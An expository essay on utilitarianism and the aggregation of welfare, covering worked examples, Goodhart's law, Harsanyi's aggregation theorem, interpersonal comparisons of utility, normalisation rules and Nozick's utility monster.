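# Maximising Total Welfare: How the Sum of Preferences Goes Wrong When It Is Optimised

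## Choosing the option with the largest total welfare

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the right choice is the one that produces the most good. In the usual version, the good is welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, and the amount of good is the sum of everybody's welfare. Jeremy Bentham first stated the view clearly in 1789, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it over the following century. In *Modern utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Broome (2002) notes that economists have contributed throughout, and among recent ones he picks out John Harsanyi. Harsanyi's theorem is a standard argument for adding utilities together.

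That gives a rule for collective choice, which is to add up the welfare each option would bring and choose the option with the largest total. The rule is simple, but it can lead to strange choices for several different reasons.

### The rule and a worked case

The rule needs a set of options S, from which somebody has to choose one. The options might be budgets, candidates or ways of sharing out a medicine. It also needs a list of n people. For each person i and each option s it needs a number uᵢ(s), that person's utility, which for the moment can stand for how well the person fares if the option comes about. Finally it needs a weight wᵢ for each person. The score of an option is

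W(s) = w₁u₁(s) + w₂u₂(s) + … + wₙuₙ(s)

and the rule is to choose

s\* ∈ argmax W(s), taken over all s in S.

"Argmax", short for "argument of the maximum", means the option at which W is largest, whereas the maximum is the largest value of W. If two options tie for the top score, the argmax contains both, and the rule does not determine which to choose. Economists call any function like W, which combines everyone's utilities into one score per option, a social welfare function. Utilitarians set every weight to 1 because they think nobody's welfare matters more than anybody else's. Dividing the sum by n gives the average instead of the total, but the same option wins as long as every option contains the same number of people.

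Take three people, A, B and C, and three options, with all weights at 1.

| Option | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Y | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Z | 20 | −1 | −2 | 17 |

Z wins because it has the largest total welfare. B and C both rank Z last and X first, so X would win any majority vote, but the rule adds up amounts of welfare rather than counting people. In going from Y to Z, B and C lose five units each and A gains eleven, so the total rises by one unit, which is enough for Z to beat Y.

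Now suppose that A's 20 is really 18. Z's total falls to 15, Y wins with 16, and Z drops from first place to a tie for last. A 10% error in one of the nine cells has changed the decision. The output doesn't show how fragile the choice is, since the argmax is Z whether Z leads by one unit or by a million. Anyone who wants to know has to look at the totals.

The total also doesn't depend on how welfare is spread across people. If ten units move from A to B and C, five each, Z becomes 10, 4, 3, with the same total of 17. Many people would call that an improvement. Under what economists call the Pigou-Dalton condition, a transfer of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one makes things better, provided it does not reverse their positions. Broome points out in *Lessons from economics* that the plain sum fails this condition, because a utilitarian ranking gives equality of welfare no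 value of its own. Other social welfare functions satisfy it, including one of Broome's examples, which adds up the square roots of people's welfare. Two people at 9 and 1 then score 3 + 1 = 4, while two people at 5 and 5 score about 4.47, though both pairs have a total of 10.

Once all effects on welfare are counted, a utilitarian is indifferent to how a given total is distributed among people. The distribution of money still matters, because it can change the total. If a hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, transferring it from the rich person to the poor one raises total welfare, so a utilitarian has reason to favour the transfer.

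### What the numbers stand for

In some cases, the meaning of uᵢ(s) is clear. If a hospital is short of a drug and uᵢ(s) is patient i's chance of recovery under allocation s, the sum is the expected number of recoveries, and the rule is to choose the allocation that maximises it. Welfare in general is harder to define, because philosophers disagree about what it consists of.

Hedonists hold that a person's welfare consists of pleasure and pain, meaning whatever feels good or bad. Desire theorists hold that it consists of getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The accounts often agree, since people tend to enjoy getting what they want, and tend to want friends. But they can disagree. Suppose a woman wants her son, who emigrated and lost touch, to prosper, and he does, but she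 never hears of it. On a simple desire theory her life has gone better, while a hedonist will say that her welfare hasn't changed.

Each account has problems. Hedonists have to count the pleasure a bully takes in someone's humiliation. People often want things because they have the facts wrong, so many desire theorists look to informed preferences, meaning what a person would want with full information and clear reasoning. A defender of the objective list has to explain how friendship can benefit a recluse who has no interest in it. These disagreements can change which option is chosen. If A's 20 under option Z reflects an intense craving that A will satisfy without much enjoyment, a desire theorist may keep the 20 while a hedonist changes it to a 2, which makes Z lose badly.

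The word "utility" is another source of confusion. Bentham used it to mean the tendency of an object to produce benefit or happiness, as Broome (1991) recalls in *Utility*. Economists later used it for the benefit itself, so that a person's utility came to mean her own good, and then gave it a further, technical meaning. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome distinguishes the two senses now in use. When economists judge policies, a person's utility is her welfare, and they enter it as such into a social welfare function. When they explain behaviour, her utility is the value of any function that represents her preferences, so one thing has greater utility for her than another if and only if she prefers it. People's preferences therefore maximise their utility by definition, which implies nothing about whether they are doing themselves any good.

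If a father prefers to give his daughter a kidney, giving it has the higher utility in the technical sense, even though it may be worse for him. Broome argues that economists tend to overlook such cases, either because they think welfare is the satisfaction of preferences or because they assume that people form their preferences by asking what is best for themselves. He advises against using "utility" to mean welfare at all. It is safer to use "welfare" for how well a life goes and "utility" for a number that represents preferences, and to leave open whether utility also measures welfare.

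Ordinal numbers show only the order in which someone ranks the options. B ranks X first, then Y, then Z, and the figures 5, 4, −1 and 100, 4, −1 represent that ranking equally well. If 100 replaces 5 in the table, X wins with a total of 110, although B's ranking has not changed. A sum of merely ordinal numbers is therefore meaningless, because the winner depends on an arbitrary choice of figures.

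Cardinal numbers contain more information than ordinal ones. Two cardinal scales for the same person can differ only in their zero point and the size of their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If u is one such scale, every other has the form au + b, where a is positive. The ratios between differences are the same on all these scales. On B's original figures, the drop from Y to Z is five times the drop from X to Y. Doubling the figures and adding 7 gives 17, 15 and 5, and the drop from Y to Z is still five times the drop from X to Y.

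The standard way to construct such scales is from preferences among gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. B's figures would fit someone who is indifferent between Y for certain and a gamble with a 5/6 chance of X and a 1/6 chance of Z, because the gamble's expected number is 5/6 × 5 − 1/6 × 1 = 4, the same as the number for Y.

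Broome thinks economists have mostly read the result as a measurement of welfare without arguing for that reading. In his counterexample, the goodness of a person's day is measured by the number of hours she spends on some activity she values. If utility measures her welfare, one hour for certain has to be as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none. Quite plausibly the certain hour is better, because risk is itself bad. Broome quotes Kenneth Arrow, who made a related point in 1951. Arrow noted that one could just as well use the square of the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale and describe people as maximising the expected square root of it. He concluded that the original scale is convenient for describing choices under risk, but that "it has nothing to do with welfare considerations". Harsanyi held that the scale does measure welfare, and Broome allows that there is more to be said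 for this position than Harsanyi himself managed to say.

Even good cardinal numbers are not enough to calculate a sum. Each person's scale has its own unit, so someone still has to judge how a unit for A compares with a unit for B. Judging that one person gains more than another loses is an interpersonal comparison, and the 17 in the table depends on several such comparisons.

### A standard and a method

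A person can accept total welfare as the standard of rightness without using the formula to make decisions. Under this standard, an option is right because its total is at least as large as any other option's. But people have to decide with the time and information they have, and a method inspired by the standard can produce less total welfare than another method would.

Suppose a committee knows that its estimates for A are often out by two or three units in either direction. If it always chooses the option with the largest estimated total, it will sometimes pick Z when the true figures favour Y. It might achieve a higher true total by refusing any option that pushes somebody below zero, or by acting only when one option leads by a wide margin. A utilitarian can consistently recommend such a policy. So an objection to maximising as a procedure may not be an objection to total welfare as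 a standard. Nor does the standard support the procedure until somebody has shown that the procedure delivers high totals.

### Three sources of strange outcomes

Suppose that somebody proposes Z and everyone else in the room recoils. What has gone wrong?

The figures may be accurate, with A gaining that much, B and C ending up below zero, and Z having the highest total. The extreme case is Robert Nozick's utility monster, which gets more out of every resource than anybody else, so maximising total welfare would give it all of them. Better surveys don't help if the option with the highest total is repellent even when the figures are exact. One can instead change the social welfare function, limit what anyone may do to B and C whatever the total, or accept Z and try to explain away the discomfort.

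Alternatively, the figures may be wrong. If somebody misread A's 18 as a 20, the measured total no longer matches real welfare. A convinced utilitarian then has as much reason to complain as anyone, because Y was the better option by utilitarian standards. Revising one's ethics would not address the problem. The useful responses are practical, such as measuring more carefully, or trusting a winner less when its lead depends on a single large entry.

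The remaining possibility is that the attempt to maximise has changed what the figures measure. A government that tries to maximise the satisfaction its citizens report might find it cheaper to talk them out of wanting good hospitals than to build any. The next survey could then be accurate, because people would be as satisfied as they said they were. More careful measurement would only confirm that satisfaction had risen, and adding the figures differently would not obviously help. The dispute is over whether the old wants or the new ones should count, and which ways of influencing people are unacceptable.

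A reply that answers one of these problems can be useless against another, so it matters which one a critic has in mind. The problems can also occur together. If A learns that the totals will decide which option is chosen, A has a reason to report 20 when the true figure is 18. The entry is then as false as if a clerk had misread it, but only because someone is using the total to choose.

### Goodhart's law

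Exaggerations like A's fall under a maxim from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary aggregates, which measure the amount of money in an economy, to control inflation. Each country picked the aggregate that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, is supposed to have said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Some disruption was to be expected after an oil shock and a property crash, but the worst breakdowns were in the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

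Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made the observation in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings the following year, lists the paper as the first to refer to the law. Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), published on a central banking blog, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. His explanation is that people whose behaviour the authorities are trying to control have an incentive to adjust it to meet the target, and the authorities have an incentive to overlook this because they want to be able to claim success.

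The version most people now quote came two decades later, from another field. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, restated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar form in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more everyone expects to get one.

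Goodhart wrote about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and income, and claimed only that it tends to collapse. Strathern's version is about a single measure and omits "tend to", which makes it easier to remember but, read literally, too strong. For example, a hospital that makes recoveries its target can still count them accurately. Both versions describe a gap that opens between a goal, the thing one wants to increase, and a measure or proxy, the quantity one actually maximises. People have since applied the name "Goodhart's law" to so many cases that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) think its meaning may have become ambiguous. Their paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguishes several ways the gap can open.

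Under the utilitarian rule, the measure is the total welfare computed from the available figures, and it becomes a target when someone chooses the option with the largest total. If the figures are exact and stay exact, the computed total always equals the true total, which is the goal. Someone who finds Z repellent even when every figure in the table is correct therefore can't appeal to Goodhart's law and has to argue against total welfare as the goal.

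## Why utilities are added, and what fixes their scales

An argument against maximising total welfare could begin by questioning why welfare is added. Somebody who thinks only welfare matters might instead multiply people's welfare figures, add their square roots, or consider only the worst-off person. Bentham told his readers to sum, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify summing in particular, and Mill wasn't explicit that he was summing. Harsanyi gave an argument for summing in 1955.

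### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem is about gambles, which are options with uncertain outcomes, and it has three premises. First, each person ranks gambles in line with expected utility theory, and so has a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. Second, a planner ranks the same gambles on behalf of society, also in line with expected utility theory. Third, the planner's ranking meets a Pareto condition. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the planner, and if somebody also finds it better, the planner does too.

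Harsanyi proved that the planner's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. One can always write the planner's utility U as

U(s) = a₁u₁(s) + a₂u₂(s) + … + aₙuₙ(s) + b

where uᵢ is person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the weights aᵢ are positive, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

None of the premises mentions adding utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows where the addition comes from, with a simple proof about two people and some fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Her utility for an apple is then 0.6. Suppose Bob's utility for a strawberry, measured the same way,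 is 0.8. The planner's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The next step is to find the planner's score for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

Consider two ways of using a coin. In the joint toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut either way. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so by the Pareto condition the planner is too, and the tosses must have the same expected score. Since two coconuts score 0, this means that

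½ × score(apple, strawberry) = ½ × score(apple, coconut) + ½ × score(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the score for the pair is the score for Ann's apple alone plus the score for Bob's strawberry alone.

The last step connects those two scores to Ann's and Bob's own scales. Let Bob have a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, and nothing changes for Bob, so the planner is indifferent as well. If α is the planner's score when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, Ann's apple must contribute 0.6α. If β is the score when Bob gets the banana and Ann the coconut, Bob's strawberry contributes 0.8β. The answer is therefore 0.6α + 0.8β, a weighted sum of the two utilities. (This proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi relied on a similar assumption and made it explicit only in 1992.)

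People who don't want to add utilities can object to the coin tosses. An egalitarian may prefer the joint toss, because the split toss guarantees that one person gets a coconut while the other gets something better. She will deny that the planner has to be indifferent between the tosses just because Ann and Bob each are. Another objection, which goes back to Peter Diamond in 1967, is to the planner's use of expected utility theory. If two patients need the same kidney and it would be equally good to give it to either, the theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing it to one of them, but many people think the coin is fairer. Both are serious objections to the premises, but anyone who accepts all the premises is committed to a weighted sum.

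The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Applying the same reasoning to two bananas shows only that α + β = 1. If α is 0.5, the apple and the strawberry score 0.7, which beats giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. If α is 0.9, they score 0.62 and lose to that option, which scores 0.9. Ann's and Bob's preferences are the same in both cases. Some statements of the theorem have no weights, but only because each person's utility is measured in a unit that already includes the weight.

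In Pivato's summary, *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, the signs of the weights depend on which Pareto condition one assumes. If the planner only has to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, a weight can be negative, so that Bob's gains count as losses. The stronger condition above makes every weight positive. If, for each person, there is also a pair of gambles where the choice matters to that person alone, the weights are unique up to a common factor, though they still needn't be equal.

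The economist Amartya Sen also wanted the weights to be independent of the utilities they apply to. Harsanyi's theorem takes one set of preferences as given, and a different set could come with different weights. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answers this complaint with a version of the theorem in which the same weights apply to every possible set of utility functions. He adds the condition that the planner's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. Equal weights require the further assumption that people are treated symmetrically.

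### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Sen had a deeper objection, which John Weymark later developed. Harsanyi adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but utilitarians want to add up welfare. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare and the weights are equal. The planner then adds up square roots, like the social welfare function in Broome's example, and prefers 5 units of welfare each for two people to 10 for one and none for the other, although the total is the same. That makes the planner a prioritarian, a person who gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. So someone can accept the theorem's premises and still reject utilitarianism.

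Harsanyi never really answered this objection. He replied that if the planner always uses these utilities to represent people's interests, refusing to call them welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen thought he could judge levels of welfare and the differences between them by introspection, without looking at anyone's gambles.

The theorem does show that attitudes to inequality must match attitudes to risk. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, if 5 units of welfare for certain are better for a person than an even chance of 10 or nothing, then an impartial planner who obeys the premises must also prefer giving two people 5 units each to giving one 10 and the other nothing. If every such gamble is exactly as good for a person as getting its expected welfare for certain, the planner is a utilitarian. Bernoulli's hypothesis is the claim that how good a gamble is for someone depends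 only on its expected welfare. Broome's example of the certain hour, in the first section, counts against it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest some indirect support for risk neutrality. Together with impartiality, the premises imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everybody, and neutrality seems the least arbitrary attitude for everyone to share. But they call this unanimity incredible, and someone who agrees could just as well take it as a reason to doubt one of the premises.

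Greaves defends Harsanyi in a different way, by questioning whether Sen's complaint has enough content to be right or wrong. Everyone can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but whether one is "twice as big" as the other depends on whether we mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. Greaves thinks that "well-being" was in a similar position before the 1940s. People could say which of two lives was better for the person living it, but their use of the word didn't settle what made one improvement twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed a way to settle it and then showed that, on this meaning, the good is a weighted sum of welfare. He can fairly be criticised for not saying that this was a proposal, but on Greaves's view he didn't confuse two quantities, because there was no second quantity with a definite scale.

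This is convincing to the extent that rival scales are hard to find. Greaves lists a few. If pleasure comes in smallest steps, one could count the steps between two states. If it depends on the firing rate of certain neurons, one could use that rate. A hedonist who believes in such a scale has an independent measure of welfare, so Sen's question is substantive for her. For those who don't, the dispute is largely about what to call the quantity that Harsanyi's planner adds up. Greaves also concedes that only weighted utilitarianism follows.

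Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, accept Sen's demand for an independent notion of welfare but still try to derive Harsanyi's conclusion. They imagine an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks outcomes by total welfare, measured however she likes, and has no views about risk. Their key assumption is that she can extend this ranking to gambles while obeying the expected utility axioms and respecting unanimous indifference. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities ranks riskless outcomes the same way as her sum of welfare. Given enough variety in the outcomes, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's welfare is a rescaled version of that person's utility. If utility were the square root of welfare, for example, the sum of utilities would favour 5 and 5 over 10 and 0, while the sum of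 welfare would rank them equally. So any planner who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must maximise a weighted sum of welfare in the old-fashioned sense.

The argument depends mainly on extending the utilitarian's ranking to gambles. If a person reasonably prefers a certain 5 units of welfare to an even chance of 10 or nothing, the old-fashioned utilitarian can't extend her ranking in the required way, so the argument doesn't apply. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that they know of no utilitarian who would reject the extension as irrelevant, and that it would be inconsistent for Harsanyi to do so. That seems right about Harsanyi, but Sen can still say that a utilitarian who cares about welfare need not accept a person's caution about gambles as a guide to how much welfare is at stake. The paper does establish that a utilitarian can't combine the sum of welfare, the expected utility axioms and the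 Pareto condition if utility and welfare diverge.

### Weighing one person's gain against another's loss

Adding people's utilities requires an exchange rate between their scales, as well as a way to space the outcomes on each scale. In the three-person table in the first section, Z had the largest total. If we multiply B's figures by 10, B's ranking stays the same, and so does every choice B would make among gambles. But the totals become 60 for X, 52 for Y and 8 for Z, so Z now has the smallest total only because we changed B's unit.

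There do seem to be facts about who gains more. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of a man who donates $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. He loses far less than the child can expect to gain, which is presumably why he donates. It is hard to say what makes such comparisons true, particularly if welfare consists in satisfied preferences. A and B each rank outcomes, but neither ranking contains any information about how the size of A's gains and losses compares with the size of B's.

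According to Broome, we compare A's gain with B's loss by judging whether the gain is worth the loss, without first measuring both on a common scale. If a committee thinks that moving A from 9 to 12 would exactly make up for moving B from 4 to 3, it has set the rate at three of A's units to one of B's. At that rate, Z is worse than Y in the table, since A gains 11 units and B's loss of 5 already counts for 15 of A's.

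This explains why Broome, in a passage that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote, regards the possibility of interpersonal comparison as "simply an assumption of the theorem". A planner who can rank every option has already judged every trade-off. Harsanyi, more cautiously, thought a rational planner must act as if she made such comparisons, even if she lacks the facts to make them objectively. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with him that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies any comparison of welfare, because the planner adds scores on her own scale.

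If Broome is right, the total can't be independent evidence about whether Z is better than Y, because someone had to judge trades of that kind to calculate it. The total can still be useful, because a committee that has settled a few easy trades can apply the same rates to a hard one, and may discover that its judgements contradict each other. But the committee can't get those rates from the preferences alone.

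### Giving everybody the same range

The usual fix is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1. Economists call the resulting sum relative utilitarianism. It gives the same answer whatever units people started with, so multiplying B's figures by 10 makes no difference. Rescaling also stops anyone from dominating the sum by reporting enormous numbers, and *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) lists this as one reason to do it.

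In the three-person case, A's utilities run from 5 to 20, B's from −1 to 5 and C's from −2 to 5. After rescaling, X wins with 2.0, ahead of Y with 1.81 and Z with 1.0. We then add a fourth option, W, worth 5 to A, −10 to B and −20 to C. Nobody would choose W, because it is by far the worst option for B and C and ties with X as the worst for A.

| Option | A | B | C | Total without W | A, with W | B, with W | C, with W | Total with W |
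|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Y | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.81 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 2.12 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 2.32 |
| W | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Adding W moves Z from last place to first. Before W was added, going from X to Z took B and C from their best option to their worst, so each lost a full point, while A gained one. W widens B's range from 6 units to 15 and C's from 7 to 25, so B now loses only 6/15 of a point and C only 7/25, a total of 0.68. A's range hasn't changed, so A still gains a full point, and Z beats X by 0.32. In effect, adding W has cut B's weight to two-fifths of what it was, and C's by even more, though nobody's preferences among X, Y and Z have changed.

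If W had been worth 6, 0 and 0, it would have made no difference, because those values lie within the existing ranges. Peitler and Schlag (2024) use this distinction in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. They call an option comparable to a menu if each person is indifferent between it and some gamble over the options on the menu. Adding or removing comparable options doesn't change the result of their menu-based rule, but an option that is worse for somebody than everything else on the menu can change it.

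One could avoid the problem by fixing each person's range over all possible options, including unavailable ones. Peitler and Schlag illustrate a reason one might do this with an example from David Pearce. A planner must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys and the fifth is cured. If the ranges are based only on x and y, the extra toy is worth a full point to each of the four, and x wins by 4 to 1. If they are based on a wider set of options that includes the death of each child, the extra toy is worth almost nothing, and y wins by nearly 5 to 4.

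But then options that nobody can choose affect the decision. Suppose W is possible but unavailable. Z wins as long as B and C dread W, and X wins if they come to think W is no worse than Z. Somebody also has to decide which possibilities count. Peitler and Schlag prove that a planner who obeys the expected utility axioms, satisfies the Pareto condition and treats people anonymously can't meet two further demands together. The first is to ignore preferences about options off the menu, and the second is to keep the ranking of the remaining options fixed when others leave the menu. If the second demand is weakened just enough to exempt options like W, the only possible rule is rescaling over the menu. If the first is weakened in the parallel way, the only possible rule is rescaling over everything possible.

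One could also equalise something other than the range. Sen pointed out that setting the worst option to 0 and the sum over all options to 1 is just as symmetrical. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively favour giving everyone the same variance, a standard measure of how spread out the figures are, and argue that this best captures the idea of an equal say. Their main concern is how to weigh rival moral theories, but the mathematics is the same. On the figures above, both alternatives share the defect of the 0-to-1 rule, since adding W changes the winner from X to Z.

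They also show that any such method produces cycles if applied afresh to each menu. With only two options, each person's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the rule reduces to a majority vote. If one person ranks the options X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. They therefore prefer to equalise across all the menus a person might face, weighting each menu by its probability.

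Even the best of these rules treats people equally only in the sense that it gives everyone's preferences the same influence, whatever is at stake for them. If A stands to gain more welfare than B and C could lose, rescaling discards that information. Rescaling can't show who has more at stake, but it may be a reasonable policy when nobody can tell.

### Looking for a common scale

Harsanyi hoped to get the missing information from preferences between being one person and being another, which Greaves and Lederman call extended preferences. In a separate argument, he imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society and would take on that person's tastes along with their place. The observer would have to compare such lives. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish, and each might also have a preference between being Makena,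 with her tastes, eating meat and being Laurence, with his, eating fish. A ranking of gambles over such alternatives would put both people's utilities on one scale.

Some philosophers doubt that extended preferences make sense, since Makena could not possibly have been Laurence. Greaves and Lederman are less worried about that, because it is good English to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, and people prefer plenty of things they can't bring about. They are more concerned that different people may have different extended preferences. Harsanyi believed that everyone would ultimately have the same ones, but Greaves and Lederman argue that being rational and well informed, in the ordinary sense, does not guarantee agreement. If Makena would rather be herself and Laurence would rather be himself, it is unclear whose scale the planner should use.

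They argue that every way of developing the idea has a serious problem. The theory may produce a ranking of welfare that overrides what people prefer for their own lives, which defeats the purpose of basing welfare on preferences. It may leave a vast number of comparisons between people without an answer. Or it may make the link between preferences and welfare holistic and ungrounded, which they find deeply unattractive. They conclude that someone who wants to base welfare on preferences should look for another basis for interpersonal comparisons.

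Gustafsson and Kowalczyk go through several more practical yardsticks, some of which health economists already use. Each rests on an assumption that a critic of the total might dispute. In a person trade-off, one asks how many people would have to receive a small benefit for it to be as good as giving one person a large benefit. If the answer is ten, the small benefit is worth a tenth of the large one. This method presupposes that welfare can be added across people. A time trade-off compares years in one state with years in another. It presupposes that a person's welfare adds up over time, so a tenth year in good health has to be worth as much as the first. One can also count just-noticeable differences in pleasure and treat every step as the same amount of welfare for everybody. By this measure, a person who notices finer differences gains more from the same rise in income, but that doesn't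 seem like a good reason to give that person the money.

Economists often use money as the scale. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, compare two ways of judging a change in prices: averaging people's utilities, and averaging their compensating variations, meaning the amount of money one could take from each person after the change while leaving them as well off as before. Both represent each person's preferences correctly, but they use different scales and can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a change is worth $110 to a rich person and costs two poor people the equivalent of $50 each. The average gain is about $3.33, but if a dollar matters twice as much to the poor, the change lowers total welfare.

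Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey consider the median, which in this example is a loss of $50. A planner who goes by the median only needs to know whether at least half of the people end up no worse off, so she doesn't have to compare what a dollar is worth to A with what it is worth to B. But she can't justify her decisions with Harsanyi's theorem, because ranking by the median violates his Pareto condition.

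## What an exactly measured total recommends

Suppose welfare is measured exactly, in units that mean the same for everyone. Nobody misreports anything, and nothing the planner does changes what people want. Which outcome has the largest total still depends on what she can vary. She may be dividing resources among a fixed group of people, or she may also be able to influence how many people there will be, or even what kinds of beings will exist.

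### Dividing a fixed amount

A planner has 10 units of some resource to divide between two people, A and B. If A gains 2 units of welfare from each unit of the resource and B gains 1, giving A everything produces the largest total, because each unit moved from B to A raises the total by 1. Giving A everything would still produce the largest total if A gained only 1.01 units of welfare from each unit of the resource.

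People usually gain less from each further unit of a resource than from the one before. Suppose A's welfare is 2√a and B's is √b, where a and b are their shares of 10 units. The total is largest when a little more of the resource would add the same welfare for either person, since otherwise the planner could raise the total by moving some from one to the other. A's welfare rises at a rate of 1/√a and B's at 1/(2√b). These rates are equal when a is four times b, so A gets 8 units and B gets 2. The total is then 7.07, compared with 6.71 for an equal split and 6.32 if A gets everything.

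| A's welfare | B's welfare | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | b | 10 | 0 |
| √a | √b | 5 | 5 |
| 2√a | √b | 8 | 2 |
| 100√a | √b | 9.999 | 0.001 |
| 100 ln(1 + a) | ln(1 + b) | 10 | 0 |

Diminishing returns can reduce the concentration of resources, but they don't always prevent it. When A's welfare is 100√a, A gets 10,000 times as much as B. B gets anything only because the first tiny amount of the resource is extremely valuable on a square-root curve. In the last row, B gets nothing, because B's first unit is worth at most 1 to B, while A's tenth unit is still worth about 9 to A.

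They do lead to an equal split when everyone's welfare depends on resources in the same way, which is why people often think of utilitarianism as egalitarian. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the equality disappears once people differ. In his example, a disabled person gets half as much welfare from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. A planner who maximises the total gives the pleasure-wizard more income, so the disabled person has less income as well as less welfare from any given amount of it. On the square-root curves above, the pleasure-wizard gets 8 and the disabled person gets 2. Compared with equal division, the disabled person's welfare falls from 2.24 to 1.41, and the pleasure-wizard's rises from 4.47 to 5.66.

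Sen limits his objection to people who are worse off and also gain less from extra income. Many people with low welfare gain more than others from extra income, and then the total favours them. Suppose a disability costs somebody 3 units of income in equipment and care but otherwise makes no difference, so that her welfare is √(a − 3) and the other person's is √b. The planner gives her 6.5 of the 10 units, and both end up equally well off. Sen's objection also assumes that the figures describe how well people's lives go. If a planner had already scaled them to reflect moral importance, wanting to help the disabled person would just mean entering a higher figure for her.

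Harsanyi and the philosopher R. M. Hare thought that maximising the total treats people equally, because it gives the same weight to the same benefit whoever receives it. Sen answers that how well off a person is overall also matters. Anyone who gives this even a little weight in its own right has rejected the plain sum, so Sen doesn't need to show that it always outweighs the size of the benefit. This is a strong objection to the plain sum, but a prioritarian can accept it.

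### The utility monster

The utility monster from the first section, which Nozick introduced in 1974, is a pleasure-wizard so extreme that the total is largest when the rest of us have been "sacrificed in the monster's maw". Giving absolute priority to the worst-off person would avoid this, but it would also mean giving everything to a creature who is always more miserable than anyone else and gains a tiny amount from every unit it gets.

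According to Dourado, in *Building a better utility monster*, the standard utilitarian reply is that no utility monster exists or can even be imagined, so accepting Nozick's conclusion has no practical consequences. This is a reasonable defence of maximising total welfare in practice, but it is less convincing as a defence of the total as a standard of rightness, because a standard is also supposed to give the right answer about cases that never arise.

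Derek Parfit gives a better reason to discount the monster in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986). He argues that for the monster to deserve all of mankind's resources, its life would have to be millions of times more worth living than anyone else's. He thinks we can't imagine such a life even dimly, and so can't use it to test a moral principle.

The monster is easier to imagine if it has an extremely long life, with its extra welfare spread over the years. But *Negative Utility Monsters* argues that once a person has had enough time to complete the central projects of her life, more years may add only a little to how well her life goes as a whole. The paper therefore starts the monster at a deeply negative level of welfare. There is no plausible cap on how bad suffering can be in total, so a creature that suffers for long enough can have as much to gain as the example requires.

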